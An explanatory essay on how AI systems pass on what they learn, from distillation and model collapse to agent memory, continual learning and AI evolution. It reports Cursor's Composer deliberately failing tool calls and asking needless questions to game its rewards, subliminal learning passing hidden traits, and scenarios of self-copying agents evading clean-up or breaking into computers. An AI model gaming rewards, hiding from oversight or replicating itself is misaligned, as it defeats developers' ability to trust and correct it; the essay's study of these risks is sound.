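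Students sometimes outperform their teachers. In the number puzzles, the teacher scored 67.4%, and a student trained only on the teacher's successful games scored 69.3% before any practice of its own. With the failures removed, the student's examples were better than the teacher's average performance. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), a student with 0.6 billion weights overtook a teacher with 8 billion on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. These were narrow tasks with answers that software can check, and the teachers were far from the best models available.

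The *Qwen3 Technical Report* offers another sign that student models learn something they would not have found alone. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the model could solve 90.0% of the problems at least once. Reinforcement learning did not change that share, while distillation raised it to 93.3%. However, the test has only 30 problems, so that gain is one problem. Distillation also added one problem on the following year's test.

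Teaching is more likely to improve the best model when several teachers have different strengths. *Motif 3* (2026) describes training seven specialist models and then combining them into one student. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same process with twelve specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding, search and safety. Each practice problem goes to only one specialist, so using more teachers doesn't increase the computation spent on grading. According to *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), DeepSeek and NVIDIA also combine specialists this way.

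This resembles sexual reproduction in David MacKay's model, where a child can inherit a combination of good genes that neither parent had. The student may be no better at mathematics than the mathematics specialist, but it can be the best model overall. Teaching may not be essential to this benefit, however. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a finding that averaging the specialists' weights recovers most of the gains. Measuring what specialisation adds would also require training one model on all the subjects with the same total computation.

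### Can generations of learners beat one long life?

Specialists learn side by side, but human culture also builds up over time. Cook and colleagues tested whether their small agents could build on what earlier generations had learned. Successive generations generally outperformed a single agent with the same total experience, whether they stored what they learned in their weights or in short-term memory. New agents saw their predecessors' behaviour but not their predecessors' weights or probabilities. They received no reward for copying, so they had to work out from the task itself when copying was worthwhile.

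In the version that relied on short-term memory, the agents first practised alongside a demonstrator that could see hidden information but made deliberate mistakes. Cook and colleagues then gave them new problems, with the previous generation as the demonstrator. On the digit task, later generations did better than the demonstrator they had trained with, so they did more than copy it.

The comparison with one long life is weaker for the route task in this version. Agents trained for that long barely learned anything, so Cook and colleagues show only the results for a shorter life. On the grid task, scores usually dipped in the last one or two attempts, when the agents had little or no help, which suggests that they still relied too much on their predecessors. The benefit doesn't always depend on someone choosing the right teacher. The researchers picked the example to follow on the grid task,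 but on the digit task newcomers could watch the whole previous generation, and in the weights version nothing identified the best performers.

Cook and colleagues' experiments took half an hour or less on at most four chips. The closest evidence from language models is mixed. Busbridge and colleagues also held total computation constant, and found that training a teacher and then a student worked less well than training the student alone. One likely reason is that Cook and colleagues' lone learners got stuck in early habits, while a language model in its main training keeps improving as it sees more text, so starting again uses computation without solving a problem.

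Reinforcement learning is closer to Cook and colleagues' tasks. Thinking Machines Lab trained a language model with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used it to teach a fresh copy of the original model. The copy matched its teacher in fewer than ten steps, using between a fiftieth and a hundredth of the computation. A second generation could therefore use nearly all its computation to learn new things. The experiment didn't test whether a second generation would get further than the first model if the first model were simply trained for longer.

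A model that acts as its own teacher may do worse than one with no teacher. *More Methods, Better Agents?* (2026) tested ways of adding this self-distillation to agent training in twelve settings. Ordinary reinforcement learning scored an average of 49.7, while four methods with self-distillation scored between 39.5 and 46.5 and used 13–19% more GPU-hours. Shah's argument for one large learner therefore still looks reasonable for language models, except where a single learner gets stuck or a good teacher already exists.

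### What gets lost or added in the copying?

A long chain of models can also lose information, as Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024. They trained a series of language models, each on text generated by the one before. The first model continued a passage about medieval church architecture fairly sensibly, but the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails.

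When models learn from other models, rare information disappears first. Suppose one passage in a thousand mentions a particular fact, and a model writes a thousand passages to train its successor. Even if the model reproduces that frequency perfectly, there is a 37% chance that none of the passages mentions the fact. The successor then can't learn the fact from them or pass it on to later models. The Polar Inuit lost the kayak in a similar way, after an epidemic killed the people who knew how to build one.

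Developers can prevent much of this loss by keeping the original data. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the human text in each generation's training, the decline was much smaller. Also in 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues studied what happens if each generation's output is added to all the earlier data instead of replacing it. In a simple statistical model, replacement adds the same amount of error in every generation, so the total after ten generations is ten times that of the first. If the data accumulate, the total is

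1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

This comes to 1.55 after ten generations and never exceeds 1.65. Small language models trained on children's stories showed the same pattern. In the retention model, the old data keep f from falling too low, because every generation can learn from them directly. In practice, though, it is getting harder to tell which new web pages people wrote.

An older version of a model can also teach a newer one skills it has lost. When Thinking Machines Lab trained a model on internal company documents, its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. The lab then used the original model as a teacher, which raised the score to 83% without erasing what the new model had learned about the company.

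How well a student copies its teacher also depends on the student. Busbridge and colleagues found that improving the teacher helps only up to a point, after which the student gets worse because it can't imitate the teacher well enough. They attribute this to a gap in learning ability between the two, which depends on training as well as size. This fits the scale-first reading of the claim, since a small student can't take full advantage of a very good teacher.

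Student models can also pick up traits that nobody meant to pass on. In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported this effect, which they called subliminal learning. They instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After removing anything that wasn't a number, they trained a copy of the original model on the sequences. When they asked this student for its favourite animal, it chose owls about 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. Harmful tendencies could spread in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

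The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and the student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues proved a result that helps explain this: if the two models start with the same weights, a small training step that makes the student's outputs more like the teacher's also tends to make its weights more like the teacher's, whatever the outputs are about. A model that only read the numbers in its context did not acquire the preference. Distillation between closely related models can therefore pass on much more than a person can see in the training data, which makes the data hard to filter.

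### Can models share their internal states directly?

AI agents that work together usually exchange text. The sender turns its internal computations into words one token at a time, and the receiver processes those words from scratch. Several research groups have tried to avoid this conversion to and from text.

When a transformer reads a token, it stores lists of numbers called keys and values in a key-value cache, which acts as its working memory of the context. Through this cache, later tokens can use most of the work its layers did on the earlier token. *Agent Primitives* (2026) points out that what a model writes next depends on this cache and not on the words themselves. If one agent's cache is joined to another's, the second agent can continue from it without reading a message from the first.

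The cache holds far more data than the text. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) gives dimensions for Qwen3-8B that work out to 73,728 numbers per token, or about 1.2 million bits at 16 bits per number. The token itself is one of roughly 150,000 possibilities, which takes only 17 bits. But a second copy of the model could compute the same cache by reading the same text, so passing the cache between copies mainly saves time.

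Different models process a text differently, so one model's cache can contain something that another could not have computed. According to *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026), different models generally need a learned translation between their caches. In *Cache-to-Cache* (2025), Fu, Min and colleagues trained a small network to do the translation, leaving both models unchanged. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was 3 to 5 percentage points higher than when the models communicated in text, and answers came about 2.5 times as fast on average.

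Most of that improvement may not have come from communication. In *Draft-KV*, Wu, Meng and colleagues (2026) repeated the test but sent the receiver the cache for an unrelated question. Fu and colleagues' translator raised the receiver's accuracy on a general knowledge test by 12.3 points over working alone, and accuracy was just as high with the unrelated cache. Training the translator had apparently made the receiver better at the test whatever the cache contained. Fu and colleagues' own results hint at this, because accuracy was nearly the same when the sender was a copy of the receiver as when it was a different model.

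Wu and colleagues then built a system in which the content does matter. The sender drafts an answer, and the receiver gets the internal states from that draft instead of from the question. The table shows accuracy on the same general knowledge test.

| Sender and receiver | Receiver alone | Sender alone | Draft sent as text | Draft sent as internal states | States from the wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
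| Qwen3-0.6B to Qwen2.5-0.5B | 37% | 45% | 43% | 46% | 37% |
| Qwen3-8B to Qwen2.5-0.5B | 37% | 75% | 72% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-4B | 72% | 75% | 79% | 80% | 70% |

In the second row, the small receiver gains 41 points, but the pair scores only 3 points higher than the sender alone, so most of the gain is again a weaker model catching up. In the third row, where the two models are closer in ability, the pair beats both of them by a clearer margin, but sending text instead works almost as well.

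Across 35 such comparisons, internal states beat text in 33, by an average of about 6 points. Both messages came from the same draft, so the states seem to preserve information that the words lose. That would make this a new transmission mode in the strict sense, because it keeps information that used to be lost. *KV Cache Translation across Heterogeneous Large Language Models* (2026) likewise distinguishes it from communication through text, output probabilities or weights. Sending a cache also changes who can receive the message, since people can't read one. However, the comparison somewhat favours internal states, because the translator was trained on science questions and the text channel had no such training.

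A bad message can also do harm. When Wu and colleagues split the evidence for a question between two small models, the receiver answered 32% of questions correctly using only its own half, but only 22% when it also received the sender's internal states. Fu and colleagues add that linking many different models is still unsolved, because each new model needs more training. *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) reports that deployed multi-agent systems still communicate only in natural language, so direct exchange of internal states can't explain why AI progress has sped up since 2024.

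## Would memory, tools and learning on the job cause a jump?

AI agents mostly pass on what they learn as text. If a coding agent discovers that a company's tests fail unless a database is running, it can write this down for the next agent, but its weights stay the same. Patel argues that a jump would come from models learning on the job, as people do, and pooling their experience. How big a change that would be depends partly on how much agents can already do with notes and tools.

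### Where can an AI system keep what it learns?

The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes learning from thinking for longer. A longer chain of reasoning can improve an answer, but it leaves the system unchanged. To learn from its work, a system has to save something that affects what it does next time.

A model can save notes in a file, documents in a searchable database, or programs to run again. Developers can also train the model further, either by changing all its weights or by leaving those alone and training an adapter, a small set of extra weights.

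| Where the lesson is | Capacity | Fidelity | Ease of sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Up to 1–2 million tokens | Exact, until the session ends | Other agents must read the same text |
| Saved notes | Almost unlimited on disk, but only what fits in the context has any effect | Exact wording, but the writer may leave out something important | Easy, for any agent that can open the files |
| Searchable database | Almost unlimited | Exact, if the search finds the right passage | Easy, for any agent with access |
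| Stored skills and tools | Almost unlimited, but the agent has to pick the right one | A program runs the same way every time | Easy, if other agents have the software it needs |
| Adapter | Small compared with the model | Can hold habits that are hard to put into words | Only between copies of the same base model |
| All the weights | Billions of numbers or more | As for an adapter, but new training can damage old knowledge | Easy to copy, hard to merge |

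Two million tokens is about 25 novels, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, while an adapter takes up about as much memory as a short phone video. A program is the most reliable way to pass on a procedure, because the next agent can run it without understanding it, much as people can prepare manioc safely without knowing about the cyanide in it. Davidson and colleagues found that tools often help as much as a fivefold increase in training computation, though only on tasks that suit them.

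Changing the weights is riskier. A model stores what it has learned across the whole network, so training it on something new can quickly destroy older abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Developers can reduce it by mixing old training data with the new.

### When do the weights have to change?

Harrington and colleagues (2026) compared eight methods in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, mostly on Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. Two methods only rewrote the model's instructions. GEPA kept whichever version scored best, and ACE maintained a growing list of advice. Four methods retrained all the weights, two of them with reinforcement learning. Of the remaining two, one compressed long texts into a small learned memory and the other made temporary changes to some weights.

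In one experiment, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about finance, and then about biology, with 500 examples of each. GEPA improved the finance score by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared after the biology stage. Only SDFT finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels. It trains the model on new material while keeping its answers close to those of its previous version.

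The comparison is somewhat unfair to written instructions, because GEPA had to fit all three subjects into one set of instructions, whereas a person would probably keep separate notes for finance and biology. Answers in the wrong format also scored zero, so the model may have lost the ability to format an answer correctly rather than the ability to find it.

Another experiment used facts that had changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. A good method should teach the model the new facts without harming its knowledge of unchanged ones. GEPA achieved the best score on changed facts, 0.24 out of 1 in the last period, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. GEPA had selected instructions by testing them only on changed facts. With SDFT, the score on unchanged facts fell by half, from 0.30 to 0.15.

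Much of that damage seems to have come from poor data, since many of the supposed changes were only edits to formatting or list order. When Harrington and colleagues removed these and gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, SDFT no longer harmed the model's knowledge of unchanged facts, but it didn't teach the model the changed ones either. Even the two reinforcement learning methods scored only about 0.22, compared with the original model's 0.17. Looking up the current Wikipedia page would probably work much better than any of these methods.

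Slow trends gave a different result. Harrington and colleagues trained the model on companies' annual reports, one year at a time from 2015 to 2020, to predict whether each company's shares would rise or fall over the next 30 days. The original model was right about half the time. On later years, SDFT eventually reached about 62%, while GEPA and ACE did badly. This suggests updating weights may work better than writing advice for collecting many weak signals. But each year had only 50 test reports, so chance alone would typically move a single year's score by about 7 percentage points.

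In the last experiment, which was the closest to real work, agents had to complete chains of tasks in an email program, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a particular message. A larger model with 32 billion weights completed 32.4% of three-step chains without help and 46.5% with a list of advice based on earlier attempts. Qwen3-8B completed no chains longer than one step until Harrington and colleagues trained it on a stronger agent's successes. It then completed 40.0% of three-step chains, 20.0% of five-step chains and 6.7% of ten-step chains.

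If every step in a chain were equally reliable, these three scores would mean that the small model succeeded at 74%, 72% and 76% of individual steps. A constant failure rate, with longer chains giving the agent more chances to fail, fits the scores as well as Harrington and colleagues' suggestion that later steps are harder because the agent has to keep track of a longer history. If steps are equally reliable, the advice raised the larger model's success at each step from 69% to 77%.

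Harrington and colleagues found that both notes and new weights helped at every length they tested. We can't tell from their results which helped more, because the two methods used different models, and the smaller model learned from a stronger agent rather than from its own experience.

### How far can a better harness go?

In *Harness Continual Learning*, Kang, Gu and colleagues (2026) left a model's weights fixed and let it revise its instructions, memories, skills, and the rules for choosing among these. An agent that learns this way can still forget, because a new note may lead it to fail at something it used to do well. In the cautious version of their system, the model could adopt a revision only if it improved performance on the current task and didn't cause failures on a sample of tasks the model had already succeeded at.

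The test used household tasks in a text game. An agent with a fixed harness completed 47% of the tasks, compared with 62% for the cautious version and 63% for one that ignored earlier successes. On earlier tasks, the cautious version's score fell by an average of 3 percentage points, compared with 11 for the other version. A rival system that stored memories of past attempts reached 61%, so most of the improvement came from having any memory.

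In a separate test on reading and reasoning, letting each revision break one earlier success gave the best average. Allowing none blocked some useful revisions, while setting no limit caused more forgetting.

Kang and colleagues also tested models of two sizes on the same series of image tasks, including finding objects and writing captions. Their results come close to a four-way test of scale and transmission.

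| Model | Average score without the learning harness | Average score with it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights | 35 | 63 |
| 27 billion weights | 47 | 68 |

The larger model alone adds 12 points, the harness alone adds 28, and the two together add 33. The harness therefore added more to the small model (28 points) than to the large one (21). Wei and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they asked models to write out their reasoning. The harness result counts against the scale-first reading, though the two models belong to different generations and other settings may also have differed.

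Some of these gains may reflect better presentation rather than new skills. The larger model's score for locating a described object in a picture rose from 43% to 91%, and clearer instructions about the expected answer could explain much of that. On the reading and reasoning tasks, well over half the total gain came from school mathematics problems, where the score rose from 65% to 96%. Such problems are easy for current models, so the harness probably didn't give the model new mathematical ability.

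Different models can also share written lessons. When a model with 27 billion weights wrote the harness revisions for one with 4 billion, the smaller model's average score rose from 35% to 46%, and it ran no more slowly. An adapter trained for the larger model would not have worked on the smaller one.

Results like these support Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI who disagrees with Patel about how much is missing. In a passage quoted by Transformer, Lambert argues that developers who keep scaling up whole systems will get something "indistinguishable from how humans do it" without solving continual learning separately. A good enough model with a long context, good notes and the right tools might do the job just as well.

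Patel's saxophone example is a reply to this view. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), he extends the example to an endless line of beginners who each add to the written notes. He argues that no student will ever play well on the first attempt, however good the notes become, because at some point the experience has to get into the brain.

The comparison works better for some skills than for others. People can't turn written instructions into finger movements without practice, but an agent can sometimes turn a skill into software. If its job were to play the saxophone, it could write a program that controls a robot, and the next agent could run that program immediately. This seems harder to do for the work of Patel's video editors, who have gradually learned what interests his audience and probably couldn't write down everything they know as rules.

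### How did Patel's expectations change?

In June 2025, Patel argued that pooled learning on the job would let AI improve quickly even if nobody found a better algorithm. A human lawyer can't absorb an engineer's ten years of experience, but he thought a single model could in effect learn every job in the world and might soon become superintelligent. He saw a 50% chance that by 2032 AI would learn office work as well as a person does.

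Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, replied that his own 50% date was the end of 2028. He expected AI to speed up AI research first, and the faster research to then produce better ways to learn. He also expected the change to be gradual, with companies retraining their models on recent work every week, then every day, before finding a more elegant method.

By December 2025, Patel also described a gradual change. He compared it to models' ability to learn from examples in their context, which GPT-3 demonstrated in 2020 and developers have improved since. He expected a company to release something it called continual learning in 2026, but thought human-level learning might take another five to ten years. In June he had already expected flawed early versions, so his timeline changed less than it seems. The bigger change was that he now expected diminishing returns from extra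 copies and no runaway lead.

His August 2026 predictions make a lasting lead look more likely again. The best model would attract the most demanding work, learn the most from it, and improve further. Companies would therefore want to release their models earlier. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally for four months before releasing it to the public. Under this kind of competition, that delay would have lost the company four months of experience. Customers would also find it harder to change supplier, since a new model would lack what the old one had learned about their business.

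These predictions fit with what he wrote in December if rivals can copy a learning method but not the experience gained by using it. The first company to succeed would then soon lose its technical advantage, but the company with the most customers might stay ahead.

Patel also expected AI models to become more different from one another as they learned from different work. Safety tests before release would reveal less about a model whose weights changed every day, so he suggested monthly or quarterly inspections instead. If one model learned from everyone, malicious users might be able to plant harmful behaviour in it.

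In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel forecast superintelligence by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. He now expected the rapid rise to come from AI that can do AI research, and his forecast no longer depended on copies pooling what they learn at work. He still thought that current models' limited ability to learn makes them less productive, as he repeated in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026).

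### What limits the benefit of more copies?

Copies of a model that do similar work will often encounter the same problems. If a problem comes up in a fraction p of jobs, the chance that at least one of n copies encounters it, when each does one job, is

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Number of copies | Chance of encountering a common problem (1 job in 100) | Chance of encountering a rare problem (1 job in 100,000) |
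|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.001% |
| 100 | 63% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

After the first few hundred copies, more copies add almost nothing on common problems, so the benefit of adding copies lasts longer where rare problems matter more. Rare problems may matter little in routine office work, but in medicine one unusual case can be very important.

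Patel suggested that improvement might follow a power law in the number of copies, as prediction error does with training computation. If the exponent were also about 0.15, going from a thousand copies to a million would remove about 65% of the remaining errors. That would be very useful, but it would look like the familiar gains from scale. The clearest jump would come when the first copies began to share what they learned, and each additional copy would then contribute less.

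Merging what the copies have learned is difficult if it is stored in their weights. Suppose 1,000 identical copies each learn a different lesson. If a developer averages their weights, the change from each lesson shrinks to a thousandth of its original size. Adding the changes together keeps each one at full size, but any lesson that all the copies learned would then change the weights a thousand times as much as intended.

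Lessons can also conflict. One customer may want dates written with the day first, and another with the month first. An agent that keeps notes can record which rule belongs to which customer, but if the lessons are stored in the model's weights, training has to teach it when each rule applies.

Developers can avoid merging weights by collecting the copies' experiences and training one model on all of them. Patel describes a version suggested by Beren Millidge, in which specialised agents do the work and a central model later learns from them in batches, through distillation. But customers would have to let developers use records of their work. Patel expects developers to offer discounts in exchange, or to keep their best models for customers who agree.

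The alternative, giving every customer a separate model, is expensive to run. A chip has to read a model's weights from memory each time it generates a token, and it can use the same reading to serve many people at once. Patel estimates that DeepSeek-V3 makes full use of its hardware only when it is generating more than 2,400 responses at the same time. One person with private weights would have nobody to share each reading with, and might get less than a hundredth of the usual efficiency. A large company with thousands of employees and agents could make enough requests to run its own version efficiently.

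Notes avoid most of this cost because everyone can use the same weights with different text. Adapters also help, since customers still share the large base model. So unless private weights turn out to be much better than notes, most people will probably use a shared model and keep what it learns about them in files.

### Is there a continual-learning overhang?

The case for an overhang begins with the two kinds of memory models already have. Their weights contain more facts than anyone could learn in a lifetime, and their context can hold whole books word for word. If a fairly simple change could move information from the context into the weights, existing models might suddenly become much more useful.

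The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt quantified a similar idea in a reply to Patel's June 2025 essay. He estimated that a human brain does the equivalent of about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and that the largest training runs would soon use 10²⁷, enough for more than 3,000 lifetimes. If a model learned as much from each experience as a person does, using no more computation, developers would already have enough computing power to make it vastly superhuman.

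This argument concerns a very large overhang, but Greenblatt doesn't expect anyone to release it all at once. He thinks AI will probably automate AI research before it learns as efficiently as a person. Until it learns that efficiently, developers can compensate with far more data and practice. He also says efficient learning might need more computation per experience than a brain uses, which would slow the rise in capability.

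Google researchers have designed models that could begin to connect the two memories. Their Titans design adds a small memory network that changes its own weights as it reads, and changes them more when the input is unexpected. A later approach, Nested Learning, updates different parts of a model at different speeds, so that the fast parts take in new information while the slow parts preserve what the model has already learned. Similarly, in the human brain, the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and the neocortex changes slowly.

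In one test, a model using part of this approach learned two little-known languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. With ordinary learning from context, the model lost much of the first language when it moved on to the second. It kept nearly all of the first language when it used three speeds of updating.

The largest models built entirely on these designs had about a billion weights, far fewer than leading models are thought to have. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Nested Learning was not a breakthrough and probably just made the model forget slightly less. A person learning a job has to work out what the problem is and what to learn from each experience, but these models still depended on people to prepare their data. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is more optimistic. According to Sequoia Capital's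 *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable".

Even if forgetting can be fixed, the gain may not be sudden, because leading companies have known about the problem for years and have strong reasons to release any partial solution. Reasoning models are a useful precedent because they also came from a new way of using existing models. The first ones were worth about a year of progress, and a similar gain from continual learning would fall far short of a ten-year discontinuity.

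### What had companies deployed by late 2026?

Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a memory made of ordinary files that several agents can read and edit at the same time. Developers can see which agent wrote each memory and restore an earlier version. They can also give every agent in an organisation read-only access to a shared store.

Anthropic added a feature called "dreaming" for Claude agents at a developer conference in May 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026). Between work sessions, the system reviews the agents' work for repeated mistakes, methods that several agents have settled on, and preferences shared by a team. It then updates their notes, either automatically or after a person checks the changes. Dreaming was still a research preview that developers had to request when Anthropic's *New in Claude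 Managed Agents* (2026) described it.

This already pools experience between agents, and it meets the test for a new transmission mode because lessons survive a session and reach agents that weren't part of it. But the lessons are stored in files, not in the model's weights. Rakuten, one of the customers, also emphasises that the memory stays inside its own workspace, so its agents learn from a much narrower range of work than Patel imagined when he described one model learning from every job in the economy.

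Some customers report very large improvements. Rakuten says its agents now make 97% fewer errors on their first attempt, at 27% lower cost. If those errors would otherwise have halved every year, this would be about five years of progress at once. Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers, saw its agents' completion rate rise about sixfold in tests of dreaming. For the rate to rise that much, the agents must have completed at most about one task in six before, so they may have been failing because of problems that a few notes could fix, such as not knowing how to handle a particular type of file. Both companies measured their own tasks, and neither result is strong evidence of how capable the model is in general.

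Limited changes to weights were also available. Google lets companies train adapters for its Gemini models. Cursor, which makes software for programmers, goes further and retrains its coding model, Composer, on what users do. According to *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions and turns their reactions into rewards. It then adjusts all the weights, tests the new version, and releases it to everyone. The cycle takes about five hours.

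Composer is the closest of these systems to Patel's idea, because one model learns from many people's work and all of them use the updated model. The measured gains were small. In a comparison between versions, users kept 2.28% more of the model's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and responses came 10.3% faster.

The model also learned some bad habits. Cursor originally threw away any example in which the model used a tool incorrectly, so Composer began to make such errors deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a penalty. Later it started asking unnecessary questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues noticed both problems and changed the rewards, but the problems show that pooled learning can spread a mistake to every user as quickly as an improvement.

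Small updates could still add up to a lot. If every five-hour cycle improved some measure by 0.1%, the measure would be nearly six times as high after a year, or about 1,750 cycles. Real gains would probably shrink as the model ran out of easy lessons. Even without that slowdown, no single update would look like a jump.

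## Is AI itself becoming a major transition?

Pooled learning like that of Cursor's Composer is a new way of passing on information. Some biologists and AI researchers ask whether AI itself belongs on the list of major transitions. Their answers differ mostly because they use different tests, which is also why biologists disagree over the 1995 list. Some look for a new way of storing and copying information, while others look for once-independent units that can now reproduce only together.

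### A new kind of replicator

Gillings, Hilbert and Kemp (2016) apply the information test in *Information in the Biosphere* and argue that digital information is a new replicator. A replicator is a pattern that spreads through copying, with some versions spreading faster than others. For example, a popular video is copied each time someone downloads it, while many tweets never spread. Unlike genetic variation, digital variation is mostly deliberate. People had edited Wikipedia more than 750 million times by 2016, usually to make a specific change. Gillings and colleagues think digital and biological information could compete, or could merge into a "superorganism" in which people and machines divide the work.

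They also compare quantities. The world stored about 5 zettabytes (5 × 10²¹ bytes) of digital data in 2014, some 500 times as much as it would take to record one genome for every living person. But all the DNA in all the cells on Earth amounts to about 1.3 × 10³⁷ bytes. Gillings and colleagues estimated that digital storage, growing by 30–38% a year, would catch up in about 110 years. The calculation is

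years = ln(DNA total / digital total) / ln(1 + growth rate)

Only the fastest growth rate in their range gives 110 years, and later growth was slower. The last two rows use estimates and forecasts by the market research firm IDC, reported in StorageNewsletter's *Total WW Storage Data at 6.8ZB in 2020, Up 17% From 2019* (2020).

| Starting point | Growth per year | Years until digital storage matches DNA |
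|---|---|---|
| 5 zettabytes in 2014 | 38% | 110 |
| 5 zettabytes in 2014 | 30% | 135 |
| 6.8 zettabytes of capacity in 2020 | 17.8% | 215 |
| 8.9 zettabytes of stored data in 2024 (forecast) | 20.4% | 188 |

At 30% growth a year, 5 zettabytes in 2014 would have become 24 by 2020, more than three times IDC's figure. The two estimates may define storage differently, which could explain part of the gap. Some published figures are much larger because they include data that people create and soon delete. FutureCIO's *IDC calls for more storage to store data* reports that 64.2 zettabytes were created or copied in 2020, and that less than 2% of this survived into 2021.

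Total storage is a poor measure of a transition. The DNA total counts the same genome again in nearly every cell of a body, and the digital total counts every copy of the same film. AI models also add little to the digital total. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 2 terabytes, so a million copies would fill 0.03% of the world's storage in 2020.

### Breeding AI or letting it run wild

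In *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution* (April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry asked under what conditions AI could undergo Darwinian evolution. Evolution needs variation, inheritance and selection. AI agents can vary in their weights, instructions or code, copies can inherit those differences, and selection occurs if some variants produce more copies than others.

AI might evolve faster than living things. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from Szathmáry's institute, explains that AI systems could pass on abilities they acquired while in use and could improve by design, without waiting for useful mutations. The evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks, in Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), adds that an AI system could borrow code from elsewhere, much as bacteria pick up resistance genes from unrelated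 bacteria.

Müller and colleagues distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide which systems to copy, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which systems spread without human control. The Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system from 2025, comes close to the border between the two. It picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model rewrite the agent's code, and tests the new version. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry points out that this is still breeding, because people chose the programming tests that determine which agents are copied and modified.

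Around 1990, the biologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a small ecosystem of programs that copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time. His original program had 80 instructions, but parasites with only 45 soon evolved and reproduced by using their neighbours' copying code.

Müller and colleagues warn that trying to remove such replicators can make them harder to remove. Suppose there are a million copies of a self-copying agent, and 100 of them have a change that helps them hide. A clean-up deletes half of the hidden copies and all but one in 10,000 of the ordinary ones, leaving about 50 hidden copies and 100 ordinary ones. The hidden type's share rises from 0.01% to a third. If the survivors multiply back to a million and the clean-up is repeated, nearly all the remaining copies will be the hidden type.

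They think even breeding may not keep AI under control. Farmers bred animals for traits such as milk or wool, which don't help an animal escape, but developers select AI for intelligence, which might help it escape. Boudry replies that chess programs have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. But chess programs can only choose moves, while AI agents can run code and copy files, so the chess example is weak evidence about agents. Boudry is more convincing when he separates ability from motive. He thinks a drive to dominate has to come from deliberate design or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

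He also argues that the many people modifying and sharing AI models are not a sign that control is already breaking down. Thousands of medieval farmers bred crops without a central plan, and the crops did not go wild. Some people will select AI for harmful purposes, but then the danger comes from those people's aims.

In *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answered that breeders can judge a complex AI system only by its behaviour, so they may miss rare failures. If a model fails catastrophically once in 100,000 uses, 10,000 tests have a 90% chance of revealing no failures, yet ten million uses will produce about 100. They also cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers to do so.

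Müller and colleagues accept that this copying did not result from evolution. Selection cannot act on identical copies, so the next thing to look for is inherited differences that affect how well copies spread. Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators need a measurable threshold for this, because the terms "breeder" and "ecosystem" are too vague to enforce.

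Szathmáry thinks the result could be a new major transition in which AI replaces or dominates humans. Brooks is more cautious because, although AI systems are becoming more complex and working in teams, similar things happen on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution.

### Could humans and AI reproduce as one?

Paul Rainey, who studies the evolution of microbes, applies the stricter test in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023). He asks only whether humans and AI could form a new individual, which would require them to vary, reproduce and pass on their traits as a pair.

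An experiment with bacteria shows how outside rules can start this process. Rainey's colleagues mixed red and green strains in 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they picked 30 communities and used samples from each to start two new ones. When they picked at random, the faster-growing green strain took over every community within 35 rounds. When they picked the communities closest to an even mix, both strains survived. Selection acted on whole communities, although the bacteria had no tendency to cooperate. Rainey expects that such partners would eventually evolve ways to keep the balance themselves, but so far the support comes from mathematical models.

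A law could play the experimenters' part for humans. It might require every child to receive an AI device containing what the parents' devices had learned. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes this and two other routes. ("Autogenic" means that one partner began as a product of the other.)

| Route | What happens to the AI | Would humans and AI reproduce as one unit? |
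|---|---|---|
| Lasting infrastructure | Companies retrain and update it, but it has no offspring | No |
| Separate AI lineages | AI systems reproduce and evolve, then form partnerships with people | Only if the partners' reproduction becomes linked |
| Inherited AI | Children receive AI shaped by their parents' use | Yes, if the rule of inheritance is reliable |

Today's language models follow the first route, which does not qualify as a major transition. They may change which people thrive, but no human–AI pair has offspring. The second route would qualify only if AI began to evolve and people became reliably tied to particular AI lineages. Rainey considers the third route the clearest candidate.

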